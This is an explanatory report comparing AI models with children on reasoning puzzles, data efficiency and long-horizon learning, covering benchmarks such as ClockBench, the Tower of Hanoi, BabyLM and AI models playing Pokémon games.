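When misreading a clock, people were typically off by three minutes and models by one to three hours. Confusing the two hands would produce errors that large. At 2:35, the long hand points at the 7 and the short hand is a little past halfway between the 2 and the 3. Somebody who swapped them would read about 7:13. They could catch the mistake only by comparing the exact positions of both hands, because at 7:13 the hour hand should be slightly past the 7.

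Extra reasoning didn't seem to help models read clocks. On an older leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, the version of the Chinese model Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length scored 14.4%, while the version that answers directly scored 39.4%. GPT-5 scored 11.1% at high reasoning effort, and its chat version scored 32.8%. ClockBench suggests that the task may require reasoning about the picture itself instead of about words. If so, clocks are hard for the same reason as BabyVision's tangled lines, and the failures are better evidence of how models see than of how well they understand time.

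### Stacking blocks under other names

In a classic planning puzzle, the solver must list the moves that will rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, one block at a time. Researchers can disguise the puzzle by replacing its words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack", for example, while keeping the rules about which moves can follow which exactly the same. The disguised version tests whether a solver has grasped those rules or is relying on familiar sentences about blocks, which would no longer help.

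Early language models did very badly on the disguised version. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better in September 2024, one of the first signs that reasoning training had improved more than exam scores. But Marcus credits Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, as perhaps the first to show that o1 also broke down as problems got harder.

In 2025, Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models 45 hard block problems, with and without the disguise. Stanford HAI's charts show these results:

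| Problems solved, out of 45 | Plain words | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (a conventional planning program) | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini | 21 | 28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 3 |

DeepSeek R1 did about as badly as critics would predict, and GPT-5 lost nearly half its score. But Gemini did better with the disguise than without it, and matched a program designed for planning. That result is hard to explain if the model was only repeating familiar text about blocks. The disguise did hurt Gemini on some other kinds of planning problem, so its performance still depended partly on the wording.

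People also find it harder to reason about meaningless terms than about everyday objects, and these figures include no human score. A twelve-year-old who can stack real blocks might give up on a page of rules about attacking and feasting. The models are more than a year old, so the table is better evidence about the systems of 2025 than about those that later learned ARC Prize's unexplained games.

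### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, reported the failure on this list that caused the biggest argument. Its main puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The solution needs only one idea, which is to move the top n − 1 discs of an n-disc tower to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the n − 1 discs onto it. The smaller tower has to move twice and the largest disc once, so the number of moves is T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since one disc takes one move, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1.

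| Discs | Moves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 127 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 13 | 8,191 |

The same method solves the puzzle with three discs or thirteen, but thirteen discs take more than a thousand times as many moves. The puzzle is therefore more useful for finding out when a model fails than why.

Apple's team tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on this and three other puzzles. A simulator checked every move. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty every model's accuracy fell to zero. Marcus, who saw the study as a serious blow to language models, notes that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and hardly any with eight discs.

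The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room to write more. When Apple's team gave them the method and asked them only to follow it, they failed at about the same size of tower. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus this was a sign that the models' process was "not logical and intelligent".

That experiment can support either side. If the models had failed because they didn't know the method, telling them should have helped. It didn't, so they probably had trouble carrying out the steps. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) makes this argument and offers two explanations for the collapse that don't imply a lack of understanding.

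One possible explanation for the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi is that they ran out of tokens. Each move takes about eight tokens to write, so 13 discs need about 65,500, slightly more than the models' limit of roughly 64,000. The other explanation is that even a small error rate makes a mistake likely over thousands of moves. A model that got each move right 99.99% of the time would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 discs without error only 44% of the time.

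Neither explanation works for Claude's failure at eight discs. The 255 moves take about 2,000 tokens to write, so the answer would fit easily even with 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The drop from seven discs to eight is also too steep to come from small mistakes adding up. If Claude solved 80% of seven-disc puzzles, which take 127 moves, its accuracy per move was about 99.8% (0.998^127 ≈ 0.8). At the same accuracy, it should have solved about 64% of the eight-disc puzzles. It solved almost none, so it must have become much less accurate at each step or stopped following the method.

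The models may have lost track of the discs. A child with a real tower can see where the discs are before every move, but a model writing out a list of moves has to remember or rewrite their positions. The models may instead have stopped working through the puzzle, which would fit with the shrinking amount of reasoning. In either case they didn't use a simple method reliably, which counts against them even if they had understood it.

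Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, though he says we should expect a computer to be better than us at long, tedious lists. That is reasonable if we're deciding whether to rely on a model, but the comparison with a child is about understanding, and a child who lost count after 200 moves could still understand the puzzle.

Apple's tests didn't let the models write and run code. Khan's team tried a model called o4-mini on another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who can be left with whom. With no tools, the model declared some solvable versions "logically impossible". With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs. Its first plan was wrong, but it ran a simulation, found the mistake and switched to a plan that worked. GPT-4o also had Python, and ran a bad plan without noticing. These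 are only a few examples, but they suggest that o4-mini's reasoning was better than its unaided lists of moves. (Critics also pointed out that some of Apple's river puzzles really were impossible, so no model could have passed them.)

A program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long, and the late-2026 models that complete huge software projects can certainly write one, so the failure is gone for most practical purposes. The 2025 results don't show whether those models can write out a thousand moves without help.

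### A blind spot in Go

KataGo, a Go program rather than a language model, was one of the best Go players in the world in November 2022, when researchers found that a predictable series of moves made it blunder in a way that even an amateur wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares add that two years later, engineers still couldn't make it robust against attacks of this kind.

Strong opponents don't play like that in ordinary games, so KataGo could play superbly against them without having learned something about the game that amateurs take for granted. Skill at Go is supposed to show a deep grasp of the board, so this failure fits the claim that AI understanding is shallow better than misreading a clock does.

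The comparison with people isn't quite fair, though. Researchers can search for a weakness in a program for as long as they like while the program stays the same. If they could play thousands of games against a person who forgot each one, they might find surprising blind spots in that person too. But an amateur who lost twice to the same trick would try to work out what had happened, while KataGo's network learned nothing between games.

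The engineers' difficulty fixing the program's weakness matters more than the original defeat. They knew about the weakness and had two years to train it away, which should have been enough if the program had only lacked a few examples. This evidence ends in late 2024, so Go programs may have improved since.

### Failures that move around

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures like these into three types. Fundamental failures come from how models are built and trained, and affect many kinds of task. Others are limited to one area, such as social reasoning. In the third type, a model seems to do well but becomes unreliable when the question changes slightly.

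Their survey connects several of the fundamental failures to mental skills that psychologists study in children. One is inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response, which a model lacks when it gives the original answer to an altered riddle. Another is working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, which the Tower of Hanoi requires. Models are also much worse than people at ignoring earlier information once newer information has replaced it.

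Song's team lists the inability to work out a rule from a few examples among the fundamental failures, but the best models now do this kind of reasoning very well in ARC-AGI-3's games. The team blames the fundamental failures partly on training models to predict the next word. That training may well make the failures more likely, but it can't make them inevitable, because pretraining still works this way and the failures have become rarer.

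The third type seems to be lasting longer. Song's team found that when developers reduce a bias in one setting, it often comes back in another. Kelly's results from late 2026 show a milder version of this. They include many visual mistakes, which are consistent with the slow progress on clocks.

### Patched or improved?

When a model stops failing a well-known problem, the company may have patched the failure by training the model on examples of that exact problem, or the model may have become better at a whole class of problems. A score on the original question can't show which happened, because a model that has seen 500 versions of the surgeon riddle will pass it, and so will a model that reads every question carefully.

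Clock reading provides the best evidence that training a model to fix a weakness can help only with examples like those in the training data. In a 2025 experiment that Stanford HAI describes, researchers trained models on 5,000 computer-made pictures of clocks. The models got better at familiar styles but still failed on real photographs, on clocks with distorted dials, and on clocks with thinner hands, which a child who has learned to read one clock can usually read.

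Illingworth thinks ClockBench scores rose because anyone can generate as many labelled clock pictures as they like, so the skill was easy to train once there was a test for it. This is plausible but hard to confirm from outside. The 5,000-picture experiment counts slightly against it, since a narrow fix shouldn't work on 180 different designs, most of them unpublished. Scores on BabyVision rose steeply over roughly the same period, as we'd expect if vision had improved in general, though the companies may instead have trained their models heavily for both tests.

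If the progress on ClockBench is general, related skills should improve too. Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (*Lost in Motion*, 2026) tested models on videos of gauges with moving needles and scales. GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Gemini 3 models did poorly, in the same spring that GPT-5.4 led ClockBench. Drawing clocks is also still difficult. Watches in adverts nearly always show 10:10, and Cazzaniga (*It's Always 10:10*, 2026) found that image generators tend to copy this. When asked for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, 20 current generators got all three right in only 34% of their pictures. Neither result proves that the progress on ClockBench was a narrow fix, because image generators are different systems from the ones that read clocks, and a moving gauge is harder to read than a still one. But the results make it hard to believe that AI systems in general have mastered dials.

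A proper test would need new questions, written after the model's training had ended, and it would need to compare the model with its predecessor. Some questions would be altered riddles that nobody had published. Others would need the same care but look nothing like riddles, such as a well-known maths problem with one condition changed, or draughts played to lose. The test should also include genuine riddles, because a company could make its model pass the altered ones by teaching it to ignore tricks altogether. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

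| | Old model | New model, if patched | New model, if better in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered riddles | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| Other altered problems | 40% | 45% | 85% |
| Genuine riddles | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The middle row matters most. A patched model could keep its score on the genuine riddles if the company had trained it on both kinds, but there would be no reason to expect that training to make it much better at draughts.

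Researchers could also make a patch themselves by training one copy of a public-weights model on nothing but altered riddles, then measuring how far the improvement spreads. Fascendini's team proposes a similar experiment. If the copy improved only on riddles, while a company's new model had improved on all the altered problems, then riddle training alone couldn't explain the company's result. If the copy improved on everything, the distinction between patching and general improvement would matter much less, because a narrow set of examples would have taught the model to check what is being asked, whatever the type of problem.

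The evidence is mixed so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% on 30 different riddles, so Google can't have fixed only the surgeon riddle, but it may have trained the model on many altered riddles. Targeted training can also leave a weakness largely in place, as it did with KataGo and the 5,000 clock pictures. A failure can disappear for a third reason, as with the Tower of Hanoi, where a model that is allowed to write a program no longer has to write out a thousand moves itself.

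## How much data a child and a model need

A company can often fix a weakness in its model by training it on thousands of extra examples, but a child learning to read a clock needs only a clock or two and a patient adult. Many researchers consider data efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, the clearest difference between people and AI systems.

### Counting the words

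Recordings of American families suggest that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. BabyLM is a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, which its organisers round up to 100 million.

AI companies rarely publish how much text they use. Alibaba did for Qwen3, a model it released in April 2025, and the figure was about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the twelve-year-old has heard. (The three-quarters is a rule of thumb for English, and Qwen3's text also includes code and more than a hundred other languages, so this ratio is rough.)

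The data gap between children and language models has widened over time. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) put it at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would take 92,000 years. At a child's pace of about 8 million words a year, it would take more than three million years to get through Qwen3's training text.

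These ratios are based on how much text companies used, which may be far more than their models needed. A company keeps adding text as long as its models' scores improve, and has no reason to stop at the amount a child gets. Much of that text also covers subjects children don't know, such as tax law and organic chemistry. A fairer comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to know and do what a twelve-year-old can. Researchers can only find that amount by training models on much less text.

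### The BabyLM contest

The BabyLM contest began in 2023. Its "Strict" track limits teams to fewer than 100 million words of training text, and "Strict-Small" limits them to fewer than 10 million, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first contest's text resembled what children hear or read, and the rest included Wikipedia.

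Many of the tests are about grammar. The model receives two nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs by the gate are barking" and "The dogs by the gate is barking", and passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Other tests check whether the model can learn to answer simple questions about a passage.

A University of Oslo team won both tracks in 2023 with ELC-BERT. This model learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, and each of its layers can draw selectively on earlier layers. In 2024 the same group did best with a model trained both to fill gaps and to predict the next word. Many other teams tried giving their models simple text first and harder text later, but this rarely helped.

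The organisers reported that the 2023 winners outscored models trained on trillions of words, but the tests were easy and a large model's extra knowledge is little help on them. None of these small models could hold a sensible conversation or explain a joke, which most twelve-year-olds can do.

The winning models also went through their text hundreds of times. A child may hear a favourite story that often, but not everything else. From 2025 the organisers allowed only ten passes.

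In the debate described earlier, Demski took experiments with small training sets as a sign that engineers could close the data gap if they tried. Benson-Tilsen replied that the small models were still much worse. Demski seems to be right about grammar, but Benson-Tilsen is right about nearly everything else. However, a model could disprove Benson-Tilsen's forecast about training on less data and still need far more text than a child does. Even the largest cut he mentioned, a factor of 3,000, would leave 9 billion words of Qwen3's text, or ninety childhoods' worth.

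### What toddlers do with 30 million words

Michael Frank, the Stanford psychologist who made the 2023 estimate, said in an August 2026 MIT Technology Review article that toddlers begin to speak in understandable sentences after about 10 to 30 million words. GPT-2 trained on 30 million words would be "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

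Frank's example exaggerates how badly a small model has to do. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and BabyLM's winners learn a good deal of grammar from a third as much text. But none of the grammar tests measures what a toddler does beyond producing grammatical sentences. A toddler who says "more juice" wants juice, expects an adult to fetch it and objects when the cup contains milk.

Frank's 2023 article lists several possible reasons why children learn language from less data. Children may start with some concepts already in place, they can connect words to what they see and touch, and they learn from people who respond to them. Caroline Rowland, who studies how children learn language, stresses that they also create their own opportunities to learn. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, she describes them crawling towards new toys and pointing at whatever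 interests them. When a child points at a dog and a parent says "dog", the child hears the word when they are most curious about the animal. A model doesn't choose its pretraining text according to what would be most useful to learn next.

Evolution may also have shaped what children experience. Linda Smith, a psychologist who studies infants, argues this in *Nature of intelligence ep 4 babies vs machines*, an episode of the Complexity podcast that Melanie Mitchell co-hosts. Smith contrasts a child's training data, "curated by evolution", with the data companies collect by scraping everything.

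### Counting what a child sees

How much data a child and a model learn from depends heavily on what we count, because word counts leave out most of a child's experience. Tan and colleagues note that language models train on much more language than people do, but on much less of every other kind of data.

In 2006 a team at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child awake for twelve hours a day has had about 190 million waking seconds by age twelve, so one eye has sent about 240 terabytes. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text takes up about 140 terabytes, so by this measure the child has had more data than the model.

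But most of those bits are repetition. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives 75 megabytes and learns almost nothing, while 75 megabytes of text would fill more than a hundred novels. Children born blind are a better reason to doubt that sight explains the gap. They get none of these 240 terabytes, yet they learn to talk and reason well, usually with only modest early delays. They still have touch, movement and people who answer them, so their experience is some evidence for Rowland's explanation over one based on the amount of data.

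### Learning from a child's camera

Researchers can test some of this by training a network on what a child saw. An early attempt used dozens of hours of video from a camera on one child's head. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports that the resulting model could match words such as "ball" and "cat" to pictures more often than not. Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who wasn't involved, thought this showed that infants might not need much specialised machinery to start learning words.

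Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, went further with a network trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. The network is given one full frame of video and only a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame shows what things look like, the network uses the visible parts of the second mainly to work out what moved.

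Once the network was trained, the team could get answers from it without teaching it any new task. To find where a mug ends and the table begins, they altered the input as if one small patch of the mug had moved. The network predicted that the rest of the mug would move too and that the table would stay put. It picked out objects about as well as several programs trained on large sets of labelled pictures. It also judged with over 90% accuracy which of two points was further away, and predicted what would happen when a hand pushed or lifted something.

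A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, about two weeks of waking life, did nearly as well on most of these tasks. The method mattered a great deal. When the team trained another video model, V-JEPA2, on the children's videos, it did clearly worse on the physics test, although the original V-JEPA2, trained on far more video, had done very well. So a better learning method can replace a lot of data, at least for vision.

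This is good evidence for Demski's view that the gap can shrink and for Benson-Tilsen's view that shrinking it takes new ideas. But it covers only a small part of what a child learns. The network can't name the mug or plan how to reach it, and the physics test didn't check whether it knows that hidden objects still exist. Aw's team compared it with other programs, not with children, assuming that people would get nearly everything right.

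### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A common defence of AI models is that a newborn has already had a kind of pretraining. Each child inherits a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary trial and error, and if we count that experience, the defence goes, a child needs far more data than any model. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum seems to agree that children have a head start. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he says that people are "intelligent from the start" at simple things and build on that, while AI starts out very dumb.

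The usual reply is that evolution could pass on very little information, because the genome is small. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, which makes about 775 megabytes in total. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or about 450 times as much. Geneticists think that only about a tenth of the genome does anything important, and that tenth has to build the rest of the body as well as the brain. It can't list the strengths of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections.

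The difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes is smaller still, at about 35 million single letters, or about 9 megabytes. Most of those differences probably have no effect, so whatever makes people so much better at learning than chimpanzees may take up no more space than a few photos on a phone.

This reply rules out the idea that babies inherit anything like a trained model's weights, but it doesn't show that they inherit no knowledge. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, long before it could have learned how by trial and error. A few megabytes is enough to encode an instinct to look at faces, a fear of heights or a tendency to expect objects to hold together. Aw's team distinguishes between inheriting content, such as a concept of an object, and inheriting machinery for learning. Their network started without a built-in concept of an object and learned one from video,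 which suggests that machinery can account for some of what looks like inherited content.

On this picture, evolution's role was more like designing a training method. A program that trains a language model can be a few pages long, while the weights it produces can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The genome seems to be more like the program. If so, the evolutionary defence explains why children learn efficiently, but it doesn't show that models learn just as well. It may even count against them, because it implies that there is a short, very effective learning method that AI companies haven't found.

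Models also benefit indirectly from evolution, because their training text came from people whose brains had already divided the world into objects, causes and motives. If we count evolution as part of the child's data, we should count at least some of it as part of the model's too.

### Is the need for data shrinking?

Pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, has recently fallen much faster than before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own measurements of how well 13 models predict code that OpenAI had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because the loss is a logarithm, these figures mean that the typical probability a model gave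 to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

The break in the trend is in some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test used little text and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the drop but thinks it has an ordinary cause. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of research and several larger training runs arrived almost together.

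Even if the drop is entirely real, it doesn't show whether models need less data. Loss falls when a company uses a larger network, more text, better text or a better method, and the chart doesn't separate these causes. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing used in training. That would help, but a model can use computing more efficiently while using data less efficiently.

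In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla performed better than DeepMind's Gopher with about the same amount of training computing, but it needed nearly five times as much text. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The computing needed for training is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, so Chinchilla's smaller size offset its extra text. Companies have mostly followed Chinchilla's example since.

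Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied the sources of gains in computing efficiency. They trained small models using different combinations of the best public training method and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Better text can also reduce the number of words a model needs, but someone first has to collect an enormous amount of text and discard most of it. The experiment used small models and fairly easy tests, and Patel and Han think that careful selection of text may matter less for large models.

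*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on an index of capabilities as 127 and 149. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two such indices show no break to match the sudden fall in loss, and that METR suspects this is because models differ in how well they use a longer answer. The practice on checkable tasks that models get in reinforcement learning is also experience, so the figure of 270,000 leaves out part of what today's models learn from.

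The direct way to measure progress is to keep the amount of text fixed and test whether newer methods learn more from it. BabyLM does this, but its tests change from year to year, so its scores are hard to compare. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford ran a cleaner experiment in 2025 with 200 million tokens, about one and a half childhoods' worth of words. They used larger networks, trained them on the text repeatedly, strongly penalised large weights, and averaged the predictions of several networks. Their projections suggested that, with enough computing power, this combination would match a standard method trained on about five times as much text.

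If a fivefold saving also worked for the largest models, it would reduce the ratio from 270,000 to about 54,000. That would be real progress, but a large gap would remain. Companies had little reason to look for such savings while they could download more text. They have more reason now, because their computing power is growing much faster than the supply of human writing.

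## Learning during a long game or a long piece of work

Our third test was about learning from hours or days of experience, as a new pupil does at school. The best-known evidence comes from a children's video game.

### Fifteen months of Pokémon

In Pokémon Red, released in 1996, the player explores a small country on foot, catches and trains creatures, and has to beat eight gym leaders, then four champions and a rival. The game waits for the player, so slow reactions don't matter, but finishing it takes many hours, and the player has to remember a lot.

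Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to play Pokémon in February 2025. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, the project's lead developer, David Hershey, says he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. Claude handled this one badly, and in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze says it took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. In *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, Yudkowsky and Soares list its repetitive loops as one sign of shallowness.

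Claude relied heavily on a harness to play the game. On each turn, the harness took a screenshot, read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory, and sent both to Claude, which chose what to do. It also provided a navigation tool, a file for notes and, for a while, a second copy of Claude that criticised the notes. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a screen overlay to make sense of the pixel art and had to work out its location again after every move.

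Other developers gave their models more help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a near-identical game, in May 2025, using supporting software that included a map and specialised helpers for finding routes and solving puzzles. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* therefore treats the Claude stream as the better test of the model itself.

*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) describes how the later Claudes got much further but still failed in strange ways. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, more than it had spent on the whole game until then. It needed a key lying on the floor, but it had decided that things on the floor were worthless. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a cave near the end of the game in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. The player has to push boulders onto switches in this cave, and according to the post,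 Opus 4.6 couldn't see them. A viewer disagreed in the comments, saying that it often noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration. Once it wrote down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its files.

Claude Opus 4.7 finally finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it gave up more quickly on plans that weren't working. Hershey had also changed the harness so that Claude could zoom in, save screenshots and press more buttons in one step, but by then he had removed the critic and some of the hints. The post attributes the win to small improvements that added up, rather than to a great leap in intelligence.

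In June Anthropic announced that its next model, Claude Fable 5, had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the model played from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. Fable therefore finished without most of the help that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had when it failed.

### Cotra's ten-year-old

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave an 80% chance that an AI would play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. Her forecast applied only to an AI with no special training for the game and no more help from its harness than Claude had. In an August post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that an AI had already done this.

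Cotra gives about 112,000 steps for Opus 4.7's win and about 50 hours for Fable's. The step count may be a mix-up, because *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* gives the same figure for the time Opus 4.5 spent in one mansion. Cotra thinks 50 hours is not far from what a ten-year-old would need. But she thinks comparing hours is unfair to the model, because the child has a much bigger brain. She would rather compare how much computing each needs to reach the same point in the game.

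She assumes that the child's brain does about 10^15 operations a second and that a leading model does about 4 × 10^11 for each token. Fifty hours is 180,000 seconds, so the comparison works out like this:

```
Child:  180,000 × 10^15              = 1.8 × 10^20 operations
Model:  1.8 × 10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^11)    = 4.5 × 10^8 tokens
```

The model could therefore process about 450 million tokens before it had used as much computing as the child.

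Anthropic hasn't published Fable's total, but qingze built a similar screenshot-only harness for the same model and published the records. A typical turn added about 1,300 new tokens, and 2,000 turns took 6 hours and 45 minutes. Fifty hours at that pace would take about 15,000 turns and 20 million new tokens, less than a twentieth of Cotra's allowance. The model also processes nearly 19,000 tokens of stored history on each turn. Even if we count those the same as new tokens, which overstates the total, it comes to about 300 million, still within Cotra's allowance.

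On Cotra's figures, the model is comfortably more efficient than the child. The weak point is the figure for the brain's computing speed, which nobody knows how to measure. Joseph Carlsmith's detailed 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second as a plausible range. At 10^13, the allowance shrinks to 4.5 million tokens, and the child is the more efficient player.

Cotra's comparison also leaves out everything that happened before the game began. Her figure of 4 × 10^11 operations per token implies a model that uses about 200 billion weights at a time, since each weight needs about two operations. Training that model on as much text as was used for Qwen3 would take about 4.3 × 10^25 operations. A ten-year-old's whole waking life comes to about 1.6 × 10^23 operations at her rate, roughly 270 times fewer. We can reasonably ignore both histories if we only want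 to know how fast each player learns a new game, but then the game has to be new to both.

### A game without a guide

People have written about this part of the Pokémon world for decades, and qingze found clear signs that Fable had learned from their writing before it played FireRed. On turn 78, Fable wrote in its notes that the rival was about to choose a creature called Charmander and that Fable would later have to deliver an item called Oak's Parcel. The game didn't mention the parcel for another 141 turns. Fable had been instructed not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it evidently couldn't stop.

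So qingze ran the same model and harness on a fan-made game that came out in January 2026 and had almost no guides, and published the results as *The Brave Wanderer*:

| Claude Fable 5, 2,000 turns of each game | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Time the model took | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Times it wrote that something had blocked it | 264 | 905 |
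| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

The model was about two and a half times slower than a person on FireRed and about ten times slower on the fan-made game. Cotra's method gives a less certain result here too. At her rates, fifty minutes of a person's play equals 7.5 million tokens. The model probably processed about 3 million new tokens, or about 40 million counting the history it looked back at, so either player could be more efficient.

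This was a single run, and the fan-made game starts with a harder maze than FireRed does, so missing guides may not explain the whole difference. But results from FireRed alone clearly overstate how fast the model learns.

The model did learn that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water. After losing a battle, it wrote a plan for the rematch, trained its creatures and won. It had much more trouble finding its way. It walked past a building with a Pokémon emblem, and when a quest sent it there five hours later, it couldn't recall where the building was. It had begun to draw a map in its own notation, but the building wasn't on it. Most twelve-year-olds would remember the building, especially since players go there to heal their team.

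### What a model uses instead of lasting memory

A child who has played a game for 50 hours plays better the next day without having to read anything first. Fable lacked this kind of continual learning because its weights didn't change during the game. Anything it learned had to be in text it could still read.

The simplest substitute is a long context, the text a model can take in at once. Models can use new information in their context very well, as they do in ARC-AGI-3's games, but a long game soon fills it. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, by michaelyliu6, gives the limit for an early version of the Claude project as 200,000 tokens. At 1,300 tokens a turn, that is enough for about 150 turns. Even a million tokens would cover fewer than 800 of the roughly 15,000 turns in a full game.

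Harnesses therefore have the model summarise its history and keep notes. In qingze's harness, the model writes a summary every 20 turns, and the harness then deletes the summarised history, including all the screenshots. Only the notes carry over word for word, until the model rewrites them.

Newer models are much better at keeping notes. According to qingze, Anthropic has reported that after 14,000 steps in a Pokémon game, an older model, Sonnet 3.5, had written 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

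But a false note can do more damage than no note. *On getting unstuck* reports that Claude blamed many of its troubles in Pokémon Red on writing down something false and then acting as though it were true. In an early run of qingze's harness, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and trusted this over the screen for more than 1,800 turns. Models can also lose good notes. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, qingze reports that Kimi K3 once overwrote an important milestone in its notes, which set it back a few hundred actions.

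Retraining is the only common substitute that changes the weights. A company collects new material, trains the model further or builds a new one, and releases the result to everybody at once, months later. It can't train the model only on yesterday's work, because a network trained only on new material tends to lose old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Privacy is another obstacle. Anthropic promises not to train new models on the records it keeps of business customers' work with Fable 5, so what the model works out at one company won't reach the next version that way.

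### Is this the real gap?

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that AI models can't learn on the job as people do. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions got. Patel thought that models had the same problem at work, where people become valuable mainly by learning from their mistakes and picking up how things are done over months. This could explain why models do so well on exams and short puzzles but haven't replaced most office workers.

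The main reply is that reading notes may be enough if the model is good at writing and using them. Anthropic tested this with Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through a tower. Keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Neither model's weights changed, so a better model can evidently get more out of notes as a substitute for updating its weights.

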